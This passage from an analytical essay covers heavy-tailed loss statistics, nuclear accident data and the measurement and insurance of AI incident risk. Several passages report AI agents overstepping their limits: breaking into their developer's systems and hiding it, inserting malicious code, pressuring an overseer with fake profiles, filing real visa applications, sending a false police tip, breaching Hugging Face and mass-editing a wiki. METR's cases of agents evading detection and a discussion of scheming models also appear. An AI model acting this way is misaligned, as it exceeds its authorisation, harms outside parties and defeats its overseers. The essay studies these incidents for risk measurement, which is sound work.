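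Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, offers a more flexible form called the generalized Pareto distribution. For many distributions it describes the excess over a sufficiently high threshold:

P(S − u ≥ y, given S ≥ u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ, and a negative ξ gives a distribution with a maximum possible loss. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. The analyst can therefore estimate from the data whether the tail is thin or heavy instead of assuming one or the other.

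*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) fits this distribution to cybercrime complaints made to the French Gendarmerie, using an algorithm that chooses the threshold automatically. It finds a heavy tail with a finite mean, which it treats as a necessary condition for insurance. But the Gendarmerie serves mainly rural and suburban areas, so the complaints it receives probably include few of the largest corporate losses. We can't safely assume that losses from failures affecting thousands of companies at once also have a finite mean.

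Fitting a power law doesn't show that the data follow one. Clauset and colleagues test the fit by simulating many data sets from the fitted power law, then find the share that lie further from their own best fit than the real data do. They reject the power law if that share is 10% or less. They then compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal, checking which makes the data more probable and whether the difference could be due to chance.

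Clauset and colleagues applied these tests to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, including wars, wildfires and blackouts. Seventeen passed the first test. Only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, gave truly convincing support for a power law over the alternatives. The lognormal was a plausible alternative for almost all of them. They also warn that two distributions can be indistinguishable within the data and still give enormously different predictions for rare, large events, as the lognormal and power law do for the invented company.

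### Nuclear accidents

The best-known comparison of a predicted tail with actual losses comes from nuclear power. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) took the predicted curve from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which later safety studies had broadly confirmed. It took the actual losses from energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool's database of 99 events that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage.

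The predicted curve drops quickly beyond $1 billion. The actual losses followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1 and no visible upper cutoff. Losses above $1 billion were roughly 100 times as frequent as predicted.

A count of the worst accidents supports the same conclusion. Safety analyses put the frequency of core damage at no more than about one in 10,000 per reactor per year, which implies about one case in the history of nuclear power. Three to five had occurred, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count separately. Sornette and colleagues caution that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions, so they turned to the larger set of losses.

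They suggest that the predictions went wrong over how accidents escalate. In their simplified model, an accident at any stage has a probability β of reaching the next, where the additional damage is Λ times as large. To grow tenfold, an accident must pass through ln 10/ln Λ stages, and it gets through each one with probability β. Multiplying these probabilities gives a power law with

α = |ln β| / ln Λ

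The predicted curve corresponds to β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, so α is about 2.2. The actual losses correspond to β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, so α is about 0.5. Errors of around 5% in two inputs are enough to turn a tail with a finite variance into one with an infinite mean. A careful analysis of each step could therefore still get the tail badly wrong, although the model doesn't prove that the safety analysts made this mistake.

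Sornette and colleagues said that the loss database, which drew on news reports and archives, was not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) expanded it to 174 events and estimated an even heavier tail, with α of about 0.55 for losses since 1980. The 2012 study had found no significant change in the distribution over time, but the larger data set showed a break around 1980, when the median loss among events above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million and the tail became heavier.

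Forecasts also changed with the data. The 2015 paper gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by the same researchers, analysed 216 events and put that period at 60 to 150 years.

Some of these researchers later built a new database, described in Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*. They consider it much higher in quality than Sovacool's, with about 900 events and official sources for more than 90% of them. They call it misleading to count accidents at experimental and weapons facilities as core damage accidents at commercial plants. They still conclude that the risk is heavy-tailed, with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima dominating the total cost. That conclusion seems fairly secure, although some of the same people were involved throughout. The particular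 values of α seem much less secure.

### Upper limits and outliers

The losses from an accident can't exceed the total that exists to be lost, so every real severity distribution has an upper limit and a finite mean. But when α is below 1, the mean depends heavily on that limit, growing roughly in proportion to the limit raised to the power 1 − α. With α = 0.5, a limit ten times as high makes the mean about three times as large.

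Wheatley and colleagues estimate that nuclear accidents cost an average of $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima. If the worst possible accident costs ten times as much, their estimate is $5.5 billion, although their formula gives closer to $4 billion. The data can't be used to determine which limit is right, because they show no sign of losses clustering near a maximum. An analyst who reports a mean for a tail like this should state the assumed limit beside it.

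A severity scale with a top level hides how extreme the worst events are. The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 1 to 7 for incidents and accidents, and Fukushima is a 7. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that Fukushima should be between 10 and 11, based on how damage rises with level on the rest of the scale.

The largest events can also lie above the fitted line if some accidents pass the point where anyone can control them. Sornette and his colleagues call such events "dragon kings". In the 2015 study, radiation releases followed a power law up to a certain size, but the four largest formed a cluster well above it. A model with a separate group for the largest releases fitted significantly better than a power law alone (p = 0.04).

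This is suggestive, but it rests on 15 releases, and the researchers chose the model after seeing the cluster. Two of the four cases are also questionable. Sornette and colleagues had left Three Mile Island out of their count of large releases because little radioactive material escaped, and the 1957 Kyshtym explosion happened at a Soviet weapons plant.

The evidence from financial losses is weaker. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage in the 174 events. In a power law with α below 1, the largest event typically accounts for about 1 − α of the total, or 45% for α = 0.55. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) notes that a 60% share corresponds to α = 0.4, so a somewhat heavier tail could explain Fukushima without a separate mechanism. Wheatley and colleagues found only borderline evidence that the three costliest accidents were outliers (p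 of about 0.1). More recently, *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) again reported a separate regime for the largest events.

### Statistics that survive a heavy tail

Power outage researchers have gone furthest in replacing the mean. Ahmad and Dobson (2024), in *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data*, grouped six years of faults in part of a US network into 3,706 events and estimated each event's cost to customers. The tail of the cost distribution had an α of 0.79. A power law with that exponent has no finite mean, so they described the risk with α and the probability that an event costs more than $3.3 million.

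These numbers are still useful for decisions. Ahmad and Dobson recalculated the past events as if repairs had been 10% faster. The probability of a large event fell by about 22%, while the shape of the tail barely changed (α rose from 0.79 to 0.82).

The SALEDI paper extends the work to five US utilities, with α between 0.71 and 1.44. Ahmad and Dobson made the mean finite by assuming that the worst possible blackout would cut off every customer for a month. They then asked how much data an analyst would need to estimate yearly harm to within about 10%. An index based on the logarithm of each event's size required 200 large events, which the utilities experience in 1.5 to 5 years. An index based on the sizes themselves required between 18,000 and 370,000 large events, and collecting enough would take about 1,200 years at the first utility.

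The result doesn't depend entirely on the power law. The tests couldn't distinguish it from a lognormal, which has a finite mean. With a lognormal, three of the five utilities would still need tens or hundreds of thousands of events, so a finite mean can be as useless in practice as an infinite one. Another utility, which serves a mainly urban area, would need only 800.

The exponent also depends on how the analyst measures severity. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) reports that, for one utility, α was 0.83 when severity was the time customers spent without power and 1.3 when it was the number of separate faults. α also varied by cause, from 0.5 for weather to 2.5 for causes other than weather and trees, though the weather figure rests on only 29 large events. An exponent estimated for dollars shouldn't be reused for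 deaths, and one estimated for all incidents together may describe none of the causes well.

The invented record shows which statistics are robust. Suppose the worst loss had been $1 billion instead of $100 million, with every other loss still at the bottom of its band.

| Statistic | Worst loss $100 million | Worst loss $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Incidents per year of at least $10 million | 1 | 1 |
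| α, estimated above $1 million | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Mean, with each loss capped at $10 million | $0.63 million | $0.63 million |
| Mean | $1.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Mean of the worst five losses | $28 million | $208 million |
| Share of the total from the worst loss | 65% | 95% |

The second and sixth rows correspond roughly to two measures of large losses common in financial risk management. Value at Risk is the loss that an event exceeds with a chosen small probability. Conditional Value at Risk is the average of the losses beyond that point. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) concludes that Value at Risk remains valid for its outage data but Conditional Value at Risk does not, because it is a mean taken over the heaviest part of the tail.

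A logarithmic index is stable, but it treats a rise from $1 million to $10 million as equal to a rise from $100 million to $1 billion, even though the second costs 100 times as much. It is good for tracking whether large events are becoming more frequent or more severe, but an insurer can't set a premium from it. The capped mean is better for that, since a policy limit caps the insurer's losses in the same way. Someone else must still bear the losses above the cap, and Wheatley and colleagues argue that only the state can be the insurer of last resort for the most extreme nuclear accidents.

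## What do AI incident records show once selective reporting is allowed for?

An average loss means little if α is 0.5 but a good deal if it is 2, so it would help to know which value is closer for AI. None of the works discussed so far fits a distribution to the deaths or dollar losses from AI incidents, though such a fit may exist elsewhere. The closest is Dacorogna and colleagues' fit to French cybercrime complaints, which aren't specific to AI. The public evidence on the tail of AI harm consists of a power law for news coverage, a comparison of incident counts with usage, and some individual cases, and all of it depends on which incidents people chose to report.

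### A power law for news coverage

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out 264,776 news reports of specific AI incidents, then grouped the reports that seemed to describe the same event into 54,386 clusters. About 30% of clusters contain a single report, 67% contain between 2 and 20, and the largest contains 151. On logarithmic axes, the upper end of the distribution of cluster sizes is roughly a straight line, with a fitted exponent of 2.53.

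That exponent describes how many news reports an incident attracts, not how much harm it did. An offensive remark by a famous chatbot can easily get more coverage than a costly fraud against a little-known company.

The paper also doesn't state which convention the exponent follows. If 2.53 is the slope of the probability density, the exceedance exponent used here is 1.53. The reported standard deviation of cluster sizes, 8.99 reports, favours that reading. Assuming the power law starts just above 20 reports, an exceedance exponent of 1.53 implies a standard deviation of about 8.7, and 2.53 implies about 7.

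The method may have shortened the tail by splitting the most heavily covered events into separate clusters. For each report, the software retrieved the 150 most similar reports by each of two measures, and the largest cluster is exactly one report plus 150 others. Zhang and colleagues tried and rejected a looser grouping rule, which put more than 260,000 reports into one cluster.

RiskNet also assigns each incident one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels, but those levels can't replace a measure of harm. They mostly reflect what a system is used for, and the model that assigned them was right only 54% of the time in tests.

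The cluster sizes are more useful as evidence about reporting. If 30% of the recorded incidents have only one report, many other incidents probably have none.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest public argument about the direction of AI losses. It argues that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the worst losses are growing.

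For the first claim, they built two indices that start at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as the number of banned accounts. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, tokens (the units of text that models process) and business spending on AI models. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

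The direction of this result is fairly robust. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio, leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The size of the fall varied greatly depending on which series were included.

| Incidents | Usage | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Ratio at the end (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | Usage index | 2023–25 | 3.8 times | 19 times | 20% |
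| AI Incident Database entries | Business spending | 2023–25 | about 2 times | 25 times | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | 2023–25 | about 3 times | 25 times | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | ChatGPT messages | 2024–25 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 87.5% |

Both figures come from the same company only in the last row, where the ratio fell by just an eighth, although over one year instead of two. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide an improvement in safety. That is plausible, but the row is also consistent with very little improvement.

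The underlying difficulty is that a recorded count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Dividing recorded incidents by use accounts for growth in use, but the ratio still depends on both the number of incidents per use and the share of incidents recorded. If the share recorded had halved between 2023 and 2025, a fall of 80% in the ratio would mean that incidents per use fell by about 61%. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing as AI failures become too routine to make the news. They call their analysis descriptive, and note that it has only three yearly data points and mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented.

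Trout and colleagues base their second claim, "signs of thickening tails", on a few cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false AI-generated statements had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families had sued chatbot makers for wrongful death. Trout and colleagues also point to Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

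These cases show that large losses are possible, but not that the tail has become heavier. If losses follow a power law, the largest of n losses typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α), even when the distribution stays the same. If the number of incidents rose 3.8-fold, as the index did, the record loss would typically rise 3.8-fold with α = 1 and 14-fold with α = 0.5. The argument from new capabilities seems stronger to us than the argument from past losses, because a model that can attack critical infrastructure could cause a kind of loss that earlier models could not.

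Both claims could be true at once. With 80% fewer incidents per use, expected harm per use would rise only if the mean loss per incident grew more than about fivefold.

The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the indices, and the co-authors include employees of insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon, as well as of OpenAI and Anthropic. These affiliations matter because the insurance business benefits if AI is safe enough to insure but dangerous enough to need insurance. The paper does describe its method and weaknesses in detail, and it states that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim.

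### How selective reporting bends the curve

Reporting affects the slope of an exceedance curve as well as its height. Suppose the true rate of incidents at or above severity s is C × s^(−α), where C is a constant. The rate of incidents near severity s is then proportional to s^(−α−1).

Now suppose that larger incidents are more likely to reach the record. Let the chance of being recorded rise as s^b until it reaches 100% at some severity c. Multiplying the two gives the recorded rate of incidents close to s:

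s^(−α−1) × s^b = s^(−(α−b)−1)

This is a power law with exponent α − b, so below c the tail looks heavier than it is. The slope is correct at c and above, where the record is complete.

We would expect a pattern like this if the average number of news reports about an incident grows as s^b. The chance of at least one report is then almost equal to that average while the average is small, and levels off near 100% once the average is large.

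An exceedance curve adds up everything to the right of each point, so it bends gradually. For b below α, the recorded curve below c is

recorded F(s) = F(c) × [α × (c/s)^(α−b) − b] / (α − b)

The table uses α = 1, b = 0.5 and c = $10 million.

| Loss of at least | True incidents per year | Chance that a loss of exactly this size is recorded | Recorded incidents per year | Recorded slope to the next row |
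|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 62 | −0.51 |
| $100,000 | 100 | 10% | 19 | −0.55 |
| $1 million | 10 | 32% | 5.3 | −0.73 |
| $10 million | 1 | 100% | 1 | −1 |
| $100 million | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | |

The true slope is −1 throughout. The record contains only 6% of the incidents but 46% of the harm from losses between $10,000 and $100 million.

The invented company's curve steepens in much the same way, with slopes from −0.40 to −0.70. Its estimates of α also rose with the threshold, which we earlier said could be due to a lognormal tail or chance. Selective reporting is a third possible explanation, and we can't tell which is right from the company's severities alone.

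The correction can change the conclusion about whether the true mean is finite. If the recorded exponent is 0.5, the true mean is infinite when b = 0 but finite when b is above 0.5. A b of 0.5 isn't extreme, since it means only that an incident 100 times as costly is 10 times as likely to be recorded.

Selective reporting can also make the tail look lighter than it is. This happens if companies settle their largest claims confidentially, which makes b negative over that range. If every incident has the same chance of being recorded, the curve is too low but its slope is correct.

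An analyst who knows the severity above which reporting is complete can fit the tail using only incidents above that level, although few may remain. Otherwise, the analyst needs a second, more complete record to measure what share of incidents at each severity the first record includes.

### What gets recorded

Self-driving cars offer such a second record, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, against 0 to 22 collisions in the mandatory reports. The two series were barely correlated (0.12), and shifting one by up to six months didn't raise the correlation much. This comparison used monthly totals, but matching individual collisions by severity would give a direct estimate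 of b, at least for collisions in California.

That estimate wouldn't apply to other kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harms. Chatbot conversations involving self-harm, described earlier, are an extreme case. By their estimates, only two of about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 were recorded.

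Companies' own disclosures are selective in another way. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, so filings may omit harms that don't cost the company money.

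A company can also withhold an incident because it has already published something similar. OpenAI agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, beginning in mid-May 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out similar incidents may be reasonable if a company is trying to describe new kinds of failure, but estimating how often incidents happen requires counting them too.

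### Legal thresholds

A legal reporting threshold removes the lower end of the distribution more abruptly. Suppose a law required companies to report every loss of at least $10 million and nothing smaller. In the example above, the recorded curve would be flat at one incident a year from $10,000 to $10 million, then follow the true curve. If companies complied fully, the slope above the threshold would be correct, so the data would be good for studying the tail.

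The data could not be used to describe a typical incident. If losses follow a power law with α = 1.5, the mean reported loss is three times the reporting threshold. If legislators raised the threshold from $10 million to $20 million, the mean would rise from $30 million to $60 million, even though incidents had not become more dangerous.

Real laws don't set such a sharp cut-off for reporting. Article 73 of the EU AI Act defines serious incidents partly by the kind of harm, so the cut-off is blurred when severity is measured in dollars. A death with little financial loss counts, but a much larger financial loss may not. California's SB 53 also limits who must report, and Mengesha and colleagues note that it applies to only a handful of developers.

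The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much can fall below such a threshold. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The wiki episode also fit Europe's rules poorly, because the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the episode was not clearly either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

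Outside researchers may not see incidents even when companies must report them. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that California doesn't require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, they found no AI-specific reporting duties beyond those of the EU, California and, from 2027, New York.

### Near misses and the laboratories' disclosures

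The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are hard to rate by severity, because many did little harm, as far as is known, but could have done much more. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had broken into the company's own systems during internal tests and in some cases tried to hide it, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In that test, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

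*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two incidents that Anthropic itself disclosed. One model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The case for plotting only the harm done is that an analyst can check it. Possible harm depends on the scenario chosen, and an analyst can imagine almost any security failure ending in catastrophe. If the curve included possible harm, the area under it would no longer equal the actual loss per year, so nobody could use it to set insurance premiums or compare it with claims.

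The case for plotting possible harm is that the outcome of a single failure depends a lot on luck. The visa applications did no known damage, but an agent with the same fault could have submitted something harmful. On a curve of actual harm, such events sit at or near zero until one of them causes serious damage. Near misses are also more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses for this reason, and also of incidents during training, testing and internal use.

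A possible compromise is to weight each near miss by the chance that it would have caused serious harm. For near miss j, let qⱼ(s) be the probability that an event of that kind does harm of at least s. Over T years, the estimated rate is

F(s) = [q₁(s) + q₂(s) + q₃(s) + …] / T

Suppose a company has 20 near misses a year, each with a 1% chance (q) of becoming a $100 million loss. Weighting each near miss by q gives a rate of 0.2 such losses a year, or one every five years. Plotting all 20 at their worst possible severity would make the rate 100 times too high, and leaving them out would make it zero. However, q is a judgement, and a tenfold error in q moves the weighted curve tenfold. We would keep the curve of harm done as the main one, draw the weighted curve separately, and state every q.

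*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It grades them by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection, rather than by estimated harm. In 25 cases the agent both knowingly exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection, but none involved an effective attempt to disable monitoring or erase logs. These grades are probably a better guide to what an agent might do next than the damage it happened to cause. But METR selected the most interesting cases from its own tests and relied heavily on companies' publications for the rest, so the 44 cases can't show how common such behaviour is. METR also warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

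Definitions of an incident also differ. Federal guidance from October 2026, as Hoefer describes it, counts an agent's significant uninstructed breach of its operator's controls as a "control incident", even if no one outside the company is affected. The visa applications would probably be an incident under that definition, but they are a near miss if severity means harm done. The OECD's monitor records the distinction in the severity field. Its entry *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), about a security weakness with no reported harm, has the severity "AI hazard", which an analyst can't place on an ordered scale.

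Selective reporting may be worse for near misses than for harmful incidents, since a near miss often has no victim to complain. Hoefer notes that a candid report is also useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors. If companies are most reluctant to describe their most alarming failures, the recorded near misses will look milder than near misses as a whole.

One of Anthropic's disclosures is more informative because it includes a denominator. The company reviewed more than 140,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. That is about one in 47,000 runs, with a 95% interval from one in 226,000 to one in 16,000 if the incidents were independent. But Anthropic attributed all three to a configuration error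 that gave the models access to the open internet. The number of runs with that error would be a better denominator, and the rate among those runs could be far higher.

### Adjusting for exposure

The right denominator for an incident rate is easiest to find for self-driving cars, where Abraham and colleagues used miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. That gives 1.67 incidents per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.3 under a Poisson model.

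Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents, but the evidence for this is weak. Adjusting for miles appears to reverse the trend, from a rise of 0.006 incidents a month to a fall of 0.023 incidents per million miles a month (p = 0.274). Neither trend is statistically significant, and they cover different periods. The count rose over 2014 to 2025 as a whole, but fell slightly, by 0.007 a month, over the four years with mileage data. The estimated fall in the rate adds up to about 1.1 incidents per million miles over those four years, which is large compared with the average of 1.67, but the data are too sparse to show whether it was real.

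The locations don't match either, because the miles are from California only and the incidents are from anywhere. If a third of the 39 incidents had happened elsewhere, the Californian rate would be 1.1 per million miles. Expanding into other states would also add incidents without adding miles, which could hide part of a real improvement. Dividing the number of collision reports required by California by the miles driven there would avoid this problem.

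Abraham and colleagues compare the 1.67 figure with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers and rightly urge caution. The database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and it omits many minor collisions.

Most AI systems have no record of use as good as mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. Bookmarks may indicate interest in the tools, but they don't measure how many deepfakes people made.

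Mengesha and colleagues offer a more general method that estimates harm and exposure separately. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using direct measurements if possible and otherwise partial sources or expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not give an estimate.

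The two trends then determine the problem's category. A problem is "escalating" when exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" when exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. It is "concentrating" when fewer people are exposed but each faces more harm, and "receding" when neither trend is getting worse.

In the chatbot example, conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Exposure tripled, while bad responses grew only 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses per conversation therefore fell by about 44%. After allowing for uncertainty, the method gives a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating".

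Those weights are less informative than they look because the two estimates aren't independent. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so harm per exposure is that share, which fell from 60% to about a third. The share comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations, but the calculation applies it to every company's chatbots. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends mainly on whether OpenAI's tests represent ordinary use and whether other companies' chatbots improved as quickly.

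The method still improves on raw counts, because readers can find the assumption that matters and dispute it. It also reveals where data are missing. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams could not be classified, partly because attackers don't report failed attempts. But each question covers one kind of event regardless of severity, so a conversation that ended in a death counts the same as one that did no lasting harm. To get a severity distribution, an analyst would have to repeat the estimate at several levels of harm, and the share of incidents recorded would probably differ at each level.

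## What does the compound Poisson model assume, and do AI incidents fit it?

Even carefully adjusted incident rates describe only the past. To set a premium, an insurer must estimate what next year's incidents could cost, which requires a model of how often incidents occur and how their losses add up. The usual choice is the compound Poisson model.

### The formula and its four assumptions

Let N(t) be the number of incidents in a period of length t, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be their severities. The total harm is

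X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Both the number of terms and the size of each term are random, and the sum is manageable only under four assumptions.

One assumption of the compound Poisson model is that incidents arrive independently, so one incident doesn't change the chance of another. The count then has a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so an analyst can work out how much the count will vary from the average rate alone. *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026), a paper on bank losses, gives the counterexample that once a bank fixes a recurring IT fault, a repeat becomes less likely. The same happens when a developer patches an AI model after an incident. If many customers share a flaw, however, one incident makes others more likely.

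The model also assumes a constant rate, which lets the analyst apply the rate from the past five years to the next year. Trout and colleagues warn that AI changes so fast that insurers' tables of past claims quickly become outdated. The analyst can account for a known change in the rate by replacing λt with the expected number of incidents over the period, but this doesn't work for changes that nobody can forecast.

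The model also assumes that each incident's severity is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This lets the analyst pool all incidents into a single curve and treat a loss from 2023 as evidence about losses in 2027. Trout and colleagues note that two products built on the same AI model can fail in very different ways, depending on their safeguards and how people use them. Pooling incidents across products is harmless while the mix of products stays the same, but gives misleading estimates when the mix changes.

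Finally, the number of incidents has no link with their severity. The mean of the total is then λt × E[Z], the expected loss that the area under the exceedance curve already gave, and the variance is just as simple:

variance of X(t) = λt × E[Z²]

If each loss in the invented record of 100 incidents is set at the bottom of its band, the yearly total has a mean of $31 million and a standard deviation of $46 million. The total would vary widely from year to year even if the risk never changed.

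Together, the assumptions also imply that each severity level forms its own Poisson process, with a rate equal to λ times that level's share of incidents. If we cut the year into short slices again, each slice has the same small chance of containing a level 4 incident, whatever the other slices contain, and that is all a Poisson process requires. The processes for different levels are also independent, so if the company had 30 small incidents in a year instead of the usual 12, it should still expect the usual number of severe ones. That is hard to believe of AI, since a bad software release could easily cause more of both.

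### From the curve to a yearly probability

By the same argument, incidents of severity s or more form a Poisson process with rate F(s). The chance of at least one such incident in a year is 1 − exp(−F(s)), which insurers call the occurrence exceedance probability. In the invented record, it is 63% at $10 million and 18% at $100 million.

A finance director may care more about the year's total losses. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026), which models attacks spreading among an insurer's customers, defines the aggregate exceedance probability as the chance that the losses in a period add up to more than a given amount. This probability rarely has a simple formula, so analysts usually estimate it by simulating many thousands of years. For each year, they draw a number of incidents from the Poisson distribution, draw that many losses from the severity distribution and add them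 up. The estimate is the share of simulated years in which the total exceeds the given amount.

A recursion named after the actuary Harry Panjer avoids the random error. The analyst rounds every loss to a multiple of some unit, such as $10,000. If f(j) is the probability that a loss equals j units and g(k) the probability that the year's total equals k units, then g(0) = exp(−λ) and

g(k) = (λ/k) × [1 × f(1) × g(k−1) + 2 × f(2) × g(k−2) + … + k × f(k) × g(0)]

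Each value follows from the earlier ones, though it takes 100,000 steps to reach $1 billion.

A power law with α = 0.5 happens to have an exact answer, and the invented record's slope is close to that. If the power law continues down to the smallest losses, the total follows what statisticians call a Lévy distribution, and

P(the year's total is at least s) = erf(0.886 × F(s))

where erf is the error function, which most spreadsheets include. The table uses a curve with α = 0.5 that matches the record's rate of one incident a year at $10 million.

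| Amount | Incidents per year of at least this size | Chance that one incident reaches it | Chance that the year's total reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 63% | 79% |
| $100 million | 0.32 | 27% | 31% |
| $1 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| $10 billion | 0.032 | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The two probabilities converge because a very large total almost always comes from one very large loss. A year's losses could reach $10 billion through a single loss of at least that size, which has a chance of about 3%, or through two losses of at least $5 billion each. Losses of $5 billion or more occur at a rate of 0.045 a year, so the chance of two in one year is about 0.045²/2, or 0.1%. For amounts this large, an analyst can read the probability for the total from the exceedance curve.

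When the loss distribution has a thin tail, the yearly total is much more likely to reach a large amount than any single loss is. Suppose a company has 20 losses a year from an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million. Its total reaches $20 million in a little under half of all years, but the chance that at least one loss reaches $20 million in a given year is about one in 24 million.

### The model in recent work on AI

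*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the compound Poisson model to describe catastrophic losses from the most advanced AI systems. It calls the model "simplistic" and adds a steady drift and small continuous fluctuations to the sudden losses. This separates gradual risk from catastrophes, but the catastrophes still follow the compound Poisson model, so the extension relaxes none of the four assumptions. The paper mainly proposes that people write scenarios of disasters that have not happened and that underwriters estimate a rate and a severity for each.

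Under the standard formulas, the estimated rate is the number of events, N, divided by the years observed, and the variance of the estimated mean severity is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single loss. If losses have a power-law tail with α of 2 or less, σ² is infinite and the second formula is useless. Carpenter and colleagues say that their general framework can handle distributions with massive extremes, but they also assume a finite mean and a moment-generating function that supplies the other moments, which rules out power laws.

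They offer one defence of independent arrivals that is specific to AI. A "scheming" model, meaning one that pursues hidden aims strategically, would avoid misbehaving in a pattern that helps anyone predict when it will do so next. This defence seems weak to us because a model can be hard to predict without acting at a constant rate. A strategic system might well wait for a good opportunity, and many copies of the same model might find that opportunity at once. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents.

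In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) recommend the loss distribution approach for AI agents. Banks use this method, which typically combines a Poisson frequency with a heavy-tailed severity. One reason they give is that a fixed base rate describes agents' harmful actions poorly. This is an odd argument for the method, because its usual Poisson version also assumes a fixed rate.

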